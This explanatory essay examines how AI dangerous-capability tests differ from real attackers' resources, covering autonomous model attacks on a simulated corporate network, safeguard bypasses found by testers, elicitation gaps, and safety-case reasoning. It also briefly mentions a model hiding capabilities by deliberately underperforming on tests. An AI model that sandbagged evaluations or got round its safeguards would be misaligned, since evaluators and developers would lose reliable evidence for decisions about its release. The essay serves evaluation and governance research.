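# Affordance gaps between AI capability tests and real attackers' environments

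## What a capability test gives a model and what an attacker has

In a dangerous capability test, an evaluator gives an AI model a task that would matter to someone planning serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or finding the mistake in a virology protocol, and scores the result. The evaluator also decides which software and documents the model can use, how many hours it has, and whether it can reach the internet. Real attackers have different resources, sometimes worse and sometimes much better, and a model's score can change a great deal with the resources it is given.

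OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, has its safeguards on when someone asks it for hacking help in a chat window. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, which use tricks to talk a model out of its rules. For its own test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disabled the safeguards and gave Astra a machine running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security-testing software. AISI connected the machine to Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and told the model to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research division. The model worked alone. A successful run took a median of 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), and the model reached the objective in every run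 that went to completion. AISI told the model nothing beyond the objective, but a serious attacker might have started with a map of the network, a list of employees and a stolen password.

### Decisions that rest on the tests

Developers run these tests largely because they have promised to act on the results. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) surveyed the twelve developers that had published safety policies by April 2026. The policies are if-then commitments, in which the developer applies predefined safeguards if a model's tested capability crosses a threshold. A developer might restrict access to verified users at a lower threshold and withhold the model from public release at a high one, as Anthropic did with Mythos because of its cyber abilities.

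Test results can also interrupt a model's development. In August 2026, OpenAI's internal evaluations of the then-unreleased Astra suggested that the model might reach the company's "critical" cyber tier. A model meets the threshold for that tier if, for instance, it can build working attacks on previously unknown flaws in hardened real-world systems without human help. OpenAI suspended internal work on Astra that lacked its new security controls, as SecurityWeek reported in *OpenAI's Upcoming Astra Model Raises Autonomous Cyberattack Concerns*.

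The decision is hardest to get right for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify without the developer's oversight. A company can tighten the filters on a hosted model after launch, or withdraw the model, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

All these decisions concern what people could do with the model, so a raw score is not enough to make them. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes measuring how much closer a model brings a particular actor to a specified harm. It describes what the actor needs as rungs on a ladder. A state, a criminal organisation or a trained expert already has some rungs (money, materials, staff, know-how), and the model adds others. The same model can therefore make little difference to a novice who still lacks most of the rungs,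 but a considerable difference to a laboratory that lacked only one.

### Affordance, capability, elicitation and safeguards

An affordance is something in a model's surroundings that lets it do or know more, such as a tool, a document, network access, time, money or a human helper. This use of the word in AI auditing follows *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, a January 2024 preprint by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues from the auditing organisation Apollo Research. The paper defines a system's available affordances as its "environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world".

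The definition does its work together with a division of capabilities:

- **Absolute capabilities** are everything a system could do under any imaginable set of affordances.
- **Contextual capabilities** are what it can do now, with the affordances it has. A model that knows how to browse the web but has no connection is absolutely capable of browsing and contextually incapable of it.
- **Reachable capabilities** also include what the system could do after obtaining further affordances for itself. A model that cannot add six-digit numbers, but can open a browser and find a calculator, has the sum within reach.

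A test measures a model's contextual capabilities in the context that the evaluator built, but the danger comes from its contextual capabilities in a context that somebody else will build. Inferring the second from the first takes an argument, which is harder to make when the model fails the test. Sharkey and colleagues point out that observing a system's behaviour can show that it has a capability but cannot conclusively show that it lacks one. A failure establishes a limit on what an attacker could do only under certain conditions.

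Papers distinguish capabilities from affordances in different ways. *A Causal Framework* treats prompts and reference databases as parts of the AI system, so adding a manual for hacking software changes the system's absolute capabilities. For comparing tests with attackers, it is simpler to count the manual as an affordance, since an attacker may or may not have it, like any other tool. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, uses "capabilities" only for the actions a system can take with its tools, and "affordances" for the system's components and design. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, separate affordances from permissions, which are the authorisations to use them. For example, a command line is an affordance, while a rule that the model must ask before running a command on it is a permission.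 This distinction matters to a company deploying an agent, but it matters less here because an attacker who controls the model can waive the rule.

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, through prompting, tools, scaffolding or further training. It overlaps with providing affordances but differs from it. Giving a model a debugger provides an affordance, while finding the instructions that make it use the debugger well is elicitation. Microsoft's safety framework lists fine-tuning, multi-agent setups and prompt optimisation among its methods, and requires that the resources behind them "be extrapolated out to those available to actors" in its threat models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored this commitment at 75% and called for more detail on the resources Microsoft assumes attackers have.

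Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitoring that stop a deployed model from helping with misuse. They can hide nearly all of a capability. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of requests for advanced cybersecurity work in tests that Axios described in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). A version for defenders, without the system-level guardrails, responded to 2%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI offers for advanced vulnerability research, responded to 95%. Removing the system-level guardrails changed so little that most refusals apparently came from the model itself. Safeguards can still be bypassed. By late 2025, AISI's testers had found a way around the safeguards of every system they had tried, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture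 yet*, though the time needed to find a general bypass rose from minutes to several hours between model generations.

### The forms that tests take

A language model by itself only produces text. The scaffold is the program that runs the model's commands, stores its notes and feeds results back to it. The token budget limits how much text the model may read and write in one attempt, measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

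In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to recover a hidden string from a vulnerable system. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which evaluators test multi-step attacks. UK AISI moved from adapting public capture-the-flag challenges to building ranges because the challenges lacked realism, stayed too simple and represented defensive monitoring poorly (Ghanem, 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*). But according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the ranges have vulnerabilities arranged into a chain, no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alert. Zero Energy, by contrast, has no planted chain of vulnerabilities and runs automated protection software.

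An uplift trial compares how people with and without an AI model perform the same task, and the choice of task can determine the result. CSIS compares two biology studies. In one, non-experts wrote protocols for recovering a virus, and the odds that a protocol was feasible were 4.7 times as high for those with a frontier model as for those with only the internet. The other, a trial with 153 participants in a physical laboratory using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on completing multistage work. A model can supply most of what a written protocol needs, but not the practised manual skill that laboratory work requires.

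A maximal-affordance test gives the model every affordance the evaluator can reasonably supply, usually with safeguards off. An ablation removes or adds one component and holds the rest fixed, so evaluators can attribute any change in the score to that component.

Scoring also depends on assumptions about attackers. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI planned 12 runs at Zero Energy for GPT-6 Astra and lost one to an infrastructure fault. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, found that the model solved 20 of 22 smaller challenges at least once. This measure is fair for an attacker who can fail unnoticed and start again, but it overstates the chances of one who gets a single try.

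### What attackers could supply

An attacker profile states an attacker's skill, knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang grades these six attributes into tiers. Some developers come close to writing such a profile. Magic, an AI company, imagined a malicious actor as skilled as a talented computer science undergraduate, with three months and $1 million of computing.

RAND, an American research institute, divides cyber operations into five classes according to the attacker's resources. It first published the classes in 2024, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces them. An amateur is one person with several days, up to $1,000 and no existing infrastructure. A crime syndicate resembles ten experienced professionals with several months, up to $1 million and major attack infrastructure already running. A leading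 state institution can put 100 people on an operation for a year with up to $10 million, and can intercept communications. A handful of top-priority state operations get 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion.

RAND defined these attacker classes for theft from AI companies, and its amateur attacker has a little security training, so the classes fit a novice in biology or chemistry only loosely. The attacker columns below are rough estimates based on these classes. Most of the test conditions come from Zero Energy.

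| Affordance | Typical test condition | Lone novice | Criminal group | State team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain software | Security tools on the test machine; none in question-and-answer tests | Free public tools, little skill with them | Own attack tools and servers | Purpose-built tools, private laboratories |
| Documents and search | Only what the evaluator loads | Public web and published papers | Also bought or stolen material | Also classified research and intercepts |
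| Knowledge of the target | The objective and little else | Whatever the target publishes | Months of reconnaissance, perhaps an insider | Spies, intercepts, long study |
| Internet access | Off at Zero Energy; on for people in many uplift trials | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tokens and time | Median of 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra | Days; up to $1,000 | Months; up to $1 million | A year or more; $10 million, rarely $1 billion |
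| Number of attempts | About a dozen per model | Few, each risking detection | Many, spread over many victims | Many, with rehearsal on a copy of the target |
| Fine-tuning | Varies; often none | Only what others have done and published | Feasible on open-weight models | Own researchers and computers |
| Safeguards | Off | On for hosted models, absent from some open-weight ones | Sometimes bypassed, or absent as for the novice | As for criminals, or own models |
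| Human help | None in autonomous tests | None | About ten professionals | 100 to 1,000 specialists |
| Defences faced | Automated protection, no security team | Those of easy targets | Ordinary corporate monitoring | Hardened networks with staff on watch |

The last row differs from the others because an attacker can choose a target but not its defences. In biology and chemistry, the corresponding obstacles are largely physical, such as getting materials and laboratory access, or passing DNA synthesis companies' checks.

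Money is a weak barrier in the cyber case. GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version of the model, also solved Zero Energy, and at AISI's prices $1,000 would pay for five median runs of it. An amateur could afford the computing but lacks a copy of the model without its safeguards, and probably lacks a first foothold in the network.

### Errors in both directions

An affordance gap is any difference between what a test supplies and what a given attacker could supply. It can lead to false reassurance, where evaluators conclude that a model lacks a dangerous capability that some relevant attacker could bring out, or to overstatement, where they conclude that attackers could do something that only the test's special conditions made possible.

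Restricted tests can easily give false reassurance. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, assumes an attacker who has general scientific literacy but no specialist training or laboratory, and who can only send queries to a commercial model. It excludes long-running autonomous agents. A low score under those conditions would provide useful evidence about that attacker but very little about a trained team running the model as an agent for a week. Because *FUSE* states its scope explicitly, applying the score to such a team would be the reader's mistake.

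Zero Energy is exposed to both errors. Several conditions made the task easier than an attack on a well-run company would be. AISI's network had no security team to detect and remove intruders. AISI also switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it was incompatible with the simulation. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services from the start without credentials, which put them in what AISI called "a position of assumed compromise", as Mathur reported. Other conditions made the task harder, since the models had no internet access or human guidance. AISI thought that better scaffolding or a bigger budget could improve the results. It presented them as minimum capabilities, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

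Whether a test result is too low or too high overall depends on the attacker. It may well be too low for a state team with its own operators and months of reconnaissance, but it is almost certainly too high for an amateur who has to use the public version of the model.

Testing with safeguards off assumes more access than an amateur who depends on a hosted model has. But AISI expects that open-weight models may show comparable cyber capabilities in 2027, as Fakti.bg reported in *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. Once anyone can download and modify a comparable model, testing with safeguards off will match the amateur's situation fairly well.

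## When a test result bounds what an attacker could do

Both Astra models broke into Zero Energy, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run, according to Help Net Security. Readers would naturally infer that an attacker with Sol could not have taken over such a network either. Developers make the same kind of inference whenever they release a model because it did badly on dangerous tasks. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that this inference usually stays implicit: if evaluators cannot get a model to do well on the test tasks, the model probably lacks the dangerous capability and is therefore safe to deploy.

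A developer can set out the inference from a test result to what an attacker could do in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a given setting. Nuclear and aviation engineers already use such arguments. An inability argument is a safety case based on the claim that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if nobody restricted it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) divides this argument into half a dozen claims that a developer must defend, including that fine-tuning reliably brings out the model's abilities and that the red team (the testers who play the attacker) can compete with real attackers.

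### The argument, premise by premise

Suppose a model has failed a test, and someone concludes that attackers would fail with it too. The conclusion follows if four things are true:

1. The test supplies at least every affordance that the attacker has.
2. Adding an affordance never lowers the chance of success.
3. The evaluator uses the affordances at least as well as the attacker would.
4. The test task is no harder than the attacker's task.

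Let S(A) be the probability that the model succeeds when it has the set of affordances A. For now, we assume that the task and the operator's skill are the same in the test and the attack. If the test includes every affordance the attacker has, and adding the test's extra affordances to the attacker's set one at a time never lowers S, then S(attacker) ≤ S(test). A 3% success rate in the test is then an upper limit on the attacker's success rate.

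The guarantee needs both conditions. If the attacker has something the test lacks, such as a diagram of the target's network, the 3% result doesn't limit S(attacker), because nobody has observed the model with that diagram. If the test supplies everything the attacker has, plus a tool that confuses the model, the attacker could do better than 3% without that tool. S(test) might still be higher than S(attacker) in either case, but the test result doesn't guarantee it.

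Premises 3 and 4 are there because the evaluator and the attacker are different people working on different tasks. With all four premises in place, the argument is a chain of inequalities:

attacker on the real target ≤ attacker on the test task ≤ evaluator with the attacker's affordances ≤ evaluator with the test's affordances

Premise 4 gives the first step, premise 3 the second, and premises 1 and 2 together the third.

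Even if the chain holds, its result is an estimate. A model that fails 12 out of 12 runs could still have a true success rate of up to 22%, at the 95% confidence level. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much more testing rare events require. Ruling out a 1% rate of harmful outputs, with a 5% risk of error, takes 299 clean trials, meaning trials with no harmful output. But 520 clean trials do little to distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from half that rate, reducing the odds of the higher rate by only about a quarter.

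A test that better distinguishes dangerous models from acceptable ones needs far fewer trials. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red-team campaign would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If that campaign fails once, the failure is as much evidence that the model is acceptable as roughly 4,400 clean prompts from an ordinary benchmark. So how much a failed attack proves depends heavily on who ran it and how.

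### Neither side has everything the other has

In Zero Energy, the models did not face the safeguards and human defenders that a real attacker may face, but they also lacked the inside documents and months of preparation that a real attacker may have. Even the lone amateur, who is worse off in most respects, has internet access, which the models lacked. AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, so its results are only indirect evidence of what a skilled operator could do by steering a model.

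Attackers have some resources that no evaluator could supply. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an argument that a model is incapable of enabling cyberattacks, and lists the ways this argument could fail. For example, a state might have a private database of vulnerabilities and use it to fine-tune a model on better examples than the evaluator has. Evaluators can watch public leaderboards for new scaffolds, but people who find a better one may have reasons to keep it to themselves.

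Premise 1 is therefore false for most pairs of test and attacker. An evaluator can bring it closer to true by supplying more affordances in the test, but this helps only if premise 2 holds.

### Extra tools can make a model worse

Premise 2 is less trivial than it looks. A person can ignore a useless tool, but language models do not reliably do so. The evidence for this comes from ordinary office, coding and research tasks rather than from misuse tests.

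In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), four models edited documents with and without tools for handling files and running code. With the tools, they had done on average 6% more damage by the end. They also read two to five times as many tokens, and models tend to perform worse on long inputs. The scaffold was basic, and a better one might have reversed the result. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) reports that tools can also hurt when a model looks something up, finds a wrong answer and discards the right one it already had.

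Giving a model more tools can also make it less accurate. When *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) expanded a library of scientific tools from 100 to 500, accuracy fell in some configurations, apparently because near-duplicates crowded out the right tool. Newer models may be less affected. In *ComplexMCP* (2026), GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did much worse with more than 300 tools, while Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 mostly maintained their performance.

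An evaluator can ensure that adding an affordance never lowers the reported score by also testing every smaller set of affordances and reporting the highest score. But testing every set can be expensive. Ten affordances can be combined in 1,024 ways, so running each combination a dozen times would cost about $2 million at $168 per run, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run at Zero Energy.

### Affordances that work together

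It would be much cheaper to test each affordance separately and add up the effects. This can go badly wrong. Take an invented case in which a model attempts an attack with or without security software, and with or without documents about the target:

| | Without documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| **Without software** | 5% | 10% |
| **With software** | 10% | 40% |

An evaluator who tests the software alone finds that it raises the success rate from 5% to 10%, and the documents alone have the same effect. With both, the success rate is 40%. Adding the two separate gains to the baseline would predict only 15%, and doubling the baseline twice would predict only 20%.

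The affordances in this example are complementary. The documents might reveal which machine is worth attacking, but only the software makes it feasible to attack that machine. Other affordances are substitutes. If a manual and a search engine provide the same information, having both is hardly better than having one, and adding up their separate effects overstates their combined effect.

Coding agents provide a real case in which documents alone did not help. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026), two agents worked on real software projects with and without files that described the project. Over 288 runs, the files made no measurable difference to whether the code worked. Khatri found that the agents failed because they lacked programming skill, which a description of the project could not supply. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) also reports no significant gain from such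 files, and higher costs.

An agent with the missing skill might still make good use of the files. Similarly, an ablation in which documents don't help a model with poor tools is weak evidence about whether they would help an attacker with good ones. Goemans and colleagues list such interactions as one reason separate scores may not capture what a model can do in the real world.

### Whether the evaluator is as good as the attacker

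The third premise compares the red team with the attacker. The fullest account of this comparison is *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research. Redwood uses the term "human-bounding elicitation" for work in which a red team stands in for a human adversary and tries to get dangerous performance out of the model by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning. If the team is at least as dangerous as the adversary, its best result is an upper bound on the adversary's. Redwood calls such a team a "bounding adversary".

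Whether a team qualifies depends mostly on how its labour and skill compare with the attackers'. A hundred full-time contractors probably outnumber the lone terrorists who might try to misuse the model, and each contractor is probably more skilled. But no team can match the whole machine-learning research community, which keeps publishing better scaffolds and training methods that terrorists can read about. Redwood Research suggests repeating the test as methods improve. The red team can read the same papers, so it stays competitive with the lone terrorist. As long as the model remains secure on the developer's servers, the developer can respond if a later result is worse.

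Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, are more pessimistic. Evaluators have to be better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities, which may require affordances that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training or the ability to fine-tune it for the dangerous task. If attackers get the weights through publication, a leak or theft, they gain these affordances too and are "on essentially the same footing" as evaluators. A safety case that depends on evaluator-only affordances therefore depends on keeping the weights secure. They thought developers' security in 2024 was far from adequate against a determined state.

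The two positions are compatible. A hundred skilled contractors may well outperform a lone terrorist even when both have the weights. But the developer can then no longer withdraw the model after a bad result, and the terrorist can wait for better methods. The evaluators may never have had an advantage over a state attacker.

Evaluators can also greatly underestimate what a model can do. GPT-4 Turbo originally exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error, in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. With a new scaffold from Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several attempts, as Barnett and Thiergart recount. Treating the 5% figure as an upper bound would have understated the model's success rate by a factor of 14 or more.

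At least one developer acknowledges in its safety framework that other actors "may put significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities" than it does, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The developer scored 50% on this criterion because it gave no reason to think that its methods match those of likely attackers.

### Whether the test task is hard for the right reasons

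A test task usually stands in for one that is too dangerous to try. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart state that this substitution is valid only if success at the test task is necessary for success at the dangerous one. If an attacker could achieve the same end another way, failure at the test task proves little.

Sol's failure at Zero Energy is evidence mainly about hardened networks. AISI designed the network to be hard and left out the real users and old systems that most companies have, which are weaknesses attackers look for. A model that cannot break into Zero Energy might therefore still do well against an ordinary company. Goemans and colleagues recommend testing the easiest harmful scenarios first, since a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. They also warn that commercial pressure could tempt evaluators to pick tasks on which the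 model does badly.

### A claim with a margin and an expiry date

A decision about misuse may not need a strict upper bound on capabilities, which Barnett and Thiergart say evaluations cannot establish. It may be enough to argue that S(attacker) is at most S(test) plus an allowance for everything the attacker has and the test lacked, and that this total is still too low to be dangerous. Clymer and colleagues call the distance between a model's performance and the dangerous level a margin of safety. I think this argument from a margin of safety is the best defense of inability arguments, provided that the margin is wide.

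A low score does not show that a model is far from succeeding. Supplying one missing affordance raised the score by 30 points in the invented example, and the Naptime scaffold raised it by 66 in a real one. Clymer and colleagues propose measuring the margin by difficulty instead, using easier versions of the task and tests of its components. A model that fails on a hardened network but easily breaks into ordinary ones may need only a good scaffold to succeed, while a model that cannot complete the first step of the easiest version is much further from success.

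The claim can also be probabilistic and limited in time. A participant in the forum discussion *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?* suggests estimating a range for the model's capability and treating the model differently if the 95% upper bound crosses an agreed threshold. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. It then extrapolated aggressively over six months and concluded that further development would pose low risk if trends held. METR was assessing the risks of automated AI research and of models replicating out of control, so its conclusion does not cover misuse, but a misuse claim could take the same form.

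Claims that a test result bounds what an attacker could do need short expiry dates when they cover future models. OpenAI's capture-the-flag scores rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. Engadget reported that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, but two did.

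The developer of a hosted model can let the claim expire, test again with the latest methods and withdraw the model if the margin is gone. An open-weight model needs a margin wide enough at release to cover every scaffold and training method that people will invent while the model is still worth using.

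## How evaluators choose and report affordances

A test result can show the limits of what an attacker could do only if the evaluator gave the model roughly the same affordances the attacker would. Several developers have promised to test with this in mind, and the European Union has set rules for how evaluators should work. Few of the developers' promises are specific enough for an outsider to check.

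### What developers promise

Astra's "critical" rating comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025. In passages that Zhang quotes, OpenAI aims to approximate "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors" and to tailor its tests to "the level of expected access". For instance, someone who can only send queries to a hosted model cannot retrain it, so a test for that attacker can leave out fine-tuning, but a test of an open-weight model has to include it.

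OpenAI also treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do, according to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. That is sensible, but it weakens the promise to match the best that attackers can manage today, which does not cover what they will manage next year. The wording may change soon, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

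The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July is more specific about attackers than about tests. One threshold concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Another concerns teams developing new ones, and Anthropic's example is a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. A model crosses this second threshold if it can replace the world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom the team would otherwise have to recruit. The April version, which Zhang quotes, gave the example of a "moderately resourced" team backed by experts. The July wording is easier to test against because it gives a rough budget and a level of training.

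However, Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in detail beforehand which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It also separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. One of those recommendations is to require a strong argument that a model won't help well-funded attackers.

As part of a plan tied to its threshold for automated research, Anthropic wants its internal red team to become better at finding jailbreaks than the combined participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. Achieving this would be good evidence that the evaluators are at least as skilled as many attackers, though only at getting past safeguards.

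The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which Zhang surveyed, describes attackers mostly by their resources, with "low to medium resourced actors" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and "well-resourced state actors" in the cyber domain. DeepMind reasons that the people who would gain most from a model's help with the first group of threats are probably worse at stealing models than a crime syndicate. If so, a realistic test of what they could do would keep the model's safeguards on, unless someone else releases a comparable model without any. Zhang quotes statements about realistic testing from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, but none from DeepMind. Meta's comes closest to a list of affordances, since it covers attackers' costs and their access to computing, restricted materials and laboratories.

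Cohere, Naver and Nvidia do not describe a particular attacker for either kind of misuse. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax mostly do not either, although they cannot withdraw a model after release.

### Duties and how much they require

Developers can demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which imposes duties on those that sign. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) interpret the code's appendices on testing in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. On their reading of Appendix 3.2, which covers elicitation, developers may provide extra affordances, such as fine-tuning, to reduce the risk that a test misses a capability or that a model hides it by deliberately underperforming. Appendix 3.4 requires developers to give evaluation teams training data, past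 results and the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) where appropriate. It treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests.

The code requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. It doesn't specify which methods meet which standard, so signatories have considerable room to decide what access they must give.

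California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* says it remains unclear what counts as a violation. If a company has promised only to "look to approximate" something, it would be hard to show that the company broke its promise.

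That assessment, from December 2025, scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. Microsoft's 75% for matching elicitation to attackers was far above any company's overall score. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the industry's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

The assessors scored whether a commitment was present in a company's written policy, not how good it was or whether the company kept it. They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification. Anthropic and Meta have issued new versions of their policies since the assessment, so their scores describe versions that no longer apply.

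### How AISI elicits a model's abilities

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* is more practical than the frameworks. The institute's Science of Evaluations team wrote it because elicitation methods were inconsistent and often failed to carry over from one model or task to another. In roughly the order in which an experiment would run, the protocol asks researchers to:

1. Establish a baseline, so that they can tell how much each later change improves the score.
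2. Choose the type of analysis and run a small pilot study, which can expose a broken tool before the expensive runs begin.
3. Guard against data leakage, and against differences between the tasks used for tuning and those used for scoring. A prompt that researchers have perfected on the test questions themselves would make the model look better than it is.
4. Provide tools, such as a command line, a programming environment or the internet, and make sure that the model uses them properly.
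5. Try prompting techniques until they run out of ones that might help, and build a good scaffold. They may also generate several answers and pick the best, or have copies of the model criticise one another.
6. Find and fix egregious failures. If a model loses points because it keeps typing commands in the wrong format, the score reflects the format more than the model's hacking skill.
7. Report what failed as well as what worked, in a common format, so that colleagues don't repeat the effort.

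AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as training with five to twenty times the compute would have.

Most of these steps raise the score towards the best anyone could get from the model. To relate the result to a particular attacker, AISI considers how well that attacker could apply elicitation techniques, whether they know enough about the subject to write good prompts and judge the answers, and how much computing they could afford. An evaluator could reflect these differences by withholding a scaffold, giving the model less expert prompts or reducing the token budget. AISI still treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as evolving norms, so two competent teams may well get different scores from the same model.

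### What outside evaluators receive

AISI and private evaluators such as Apollo Research can use only the access that a developer grants them before release. Charnock and colleagues separate this access into what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. They propose three levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
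|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queries, including to versions without safety training; filters switched on or off; the model's written reasoning | System prompt, the deployed model's tools, brief statements about internal results | At least 20 business days |
| 2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; the probabilities behind each token | Tool settings, detailed evaluation methods | At least 20 business days |
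| 3 | The model's internal states; custom training methods | Full internal reports, design of the developer's own scaffold | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues think that developers could offer the second level today. Evaluators had not yet tried the third on a closed model.

Evaluators often get much less time than even the first level requires. Some get no access before release, and others get less than a week. AISI and Apollo Research had at most a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study's longest category of access is more than 20 business days, but it found no company that appeared to have given outside evaluators that much time.

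Evaluators with one to three weeks can run public benchmarks and try known prompting techniques, but they usually can't design a new test, build a scaffold for the model or repeat failed runs. Attackers often take longer. Zhang cites a study of terrorism in the United States in which about four-fifths of the 272 cases with usable timing data took more than ten days to plan. The comparison exaggerates attackers' advantage, because much of planning doesn't involve consulting a model. Still, a week-long test provides little evidence about what someone could do after spending months learning to use the model well.

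A short test can also overstate a capability, because the evaluators have no time to check a surprising success. But during a longer test, the developer may keep changing the model, so the evaluators end up testing a different version from the one the developer releases.

### Why evaluators and developers restrict tests

The most obvious reason evaluators limit affordances is to save time and money. Outside tests take up developers' staff time and can delay a release. According to AI Lab Watch, OpenAI plans to run cheap "scalable evaluations" regularly and rigorous "deep dives" less often. Small token budgets also save money, but AISI has found that models succeed at more cyber tasks with larger budgets, so a small budget can make a model look less capable than it is.

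Evaluators also restrict tests to keep the results comparable. *FUSE* ran the same chemical and biological tests on twelve commercial models, and giving each model different help would have made the results less informative. But a standard test doesn't always match the attacker it is meant to represent. *FUSE* assumes an attacker with no subject expertise, yet its prompts draw on material compiled by experts, and an automated system presses models harder when they refuse. The scores therefore apply to a novice with an expert's templates. *FUSE* describes this choice as deliberately cautious, which is reasonable for a safety test, but an ordinary novice would probably do worse.

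Developers also have commercial secrets to protect. Token probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and an evaluator who works for several companies might carry knowledge from one to another. Test reports may contain dangerous information about biology or weaknesses in safeguards. Developers sometimes provide an assurance instead of the details. In one case that Charnock and colleagues cite, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This might reassure an evaluator, but it does little to help them find what their test missed.

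Finally, the tests can be dangerous. A version of the model without safety training would be useful to a criminal if it leaked, and a model attempting cyberattacks might reach real systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* includes keeping models in sandboxes (isolated computer environments) during research, and AISI no longer gives models internet access by default.

Some of these restrictions are avoidable. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators can study a model's internal workings through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Developers can also use temporary accounts, activity logs and secure rooms for reading documents, as other industries do for audits.

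### What developers disclosed in 2026

In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the report released with the model in February 2026), Anthropic said that even after extensive tests it could not confidently rule out that the model would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction, as Zhang recounts. It warned that ruling out the next threshold might soon be difficult or impossible. Experts who tested the model suggested that it could speed up a researcher's work but could not produce truly novel ideas. For the later Claude Mythos Preview, experts likewise judged the model useful for increasing the speed and breadth of biological research.

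Such judgements depend on who the experts were and what resources they had. To apply the finding to a state attacker, a reader would need to know how many experts took part, how long they worked, and which tools and model version they used.

OpenAI's rating of Astra has a similar problem. OpenAI stated that the model can attack many well-protected systems on its own "with the right tools and access", but tools and access are much of what separates an amateur attacker from a state. The rating shows that some well-equipped attacker could use Astra this way, but not how well equipped that attacker would have to be.

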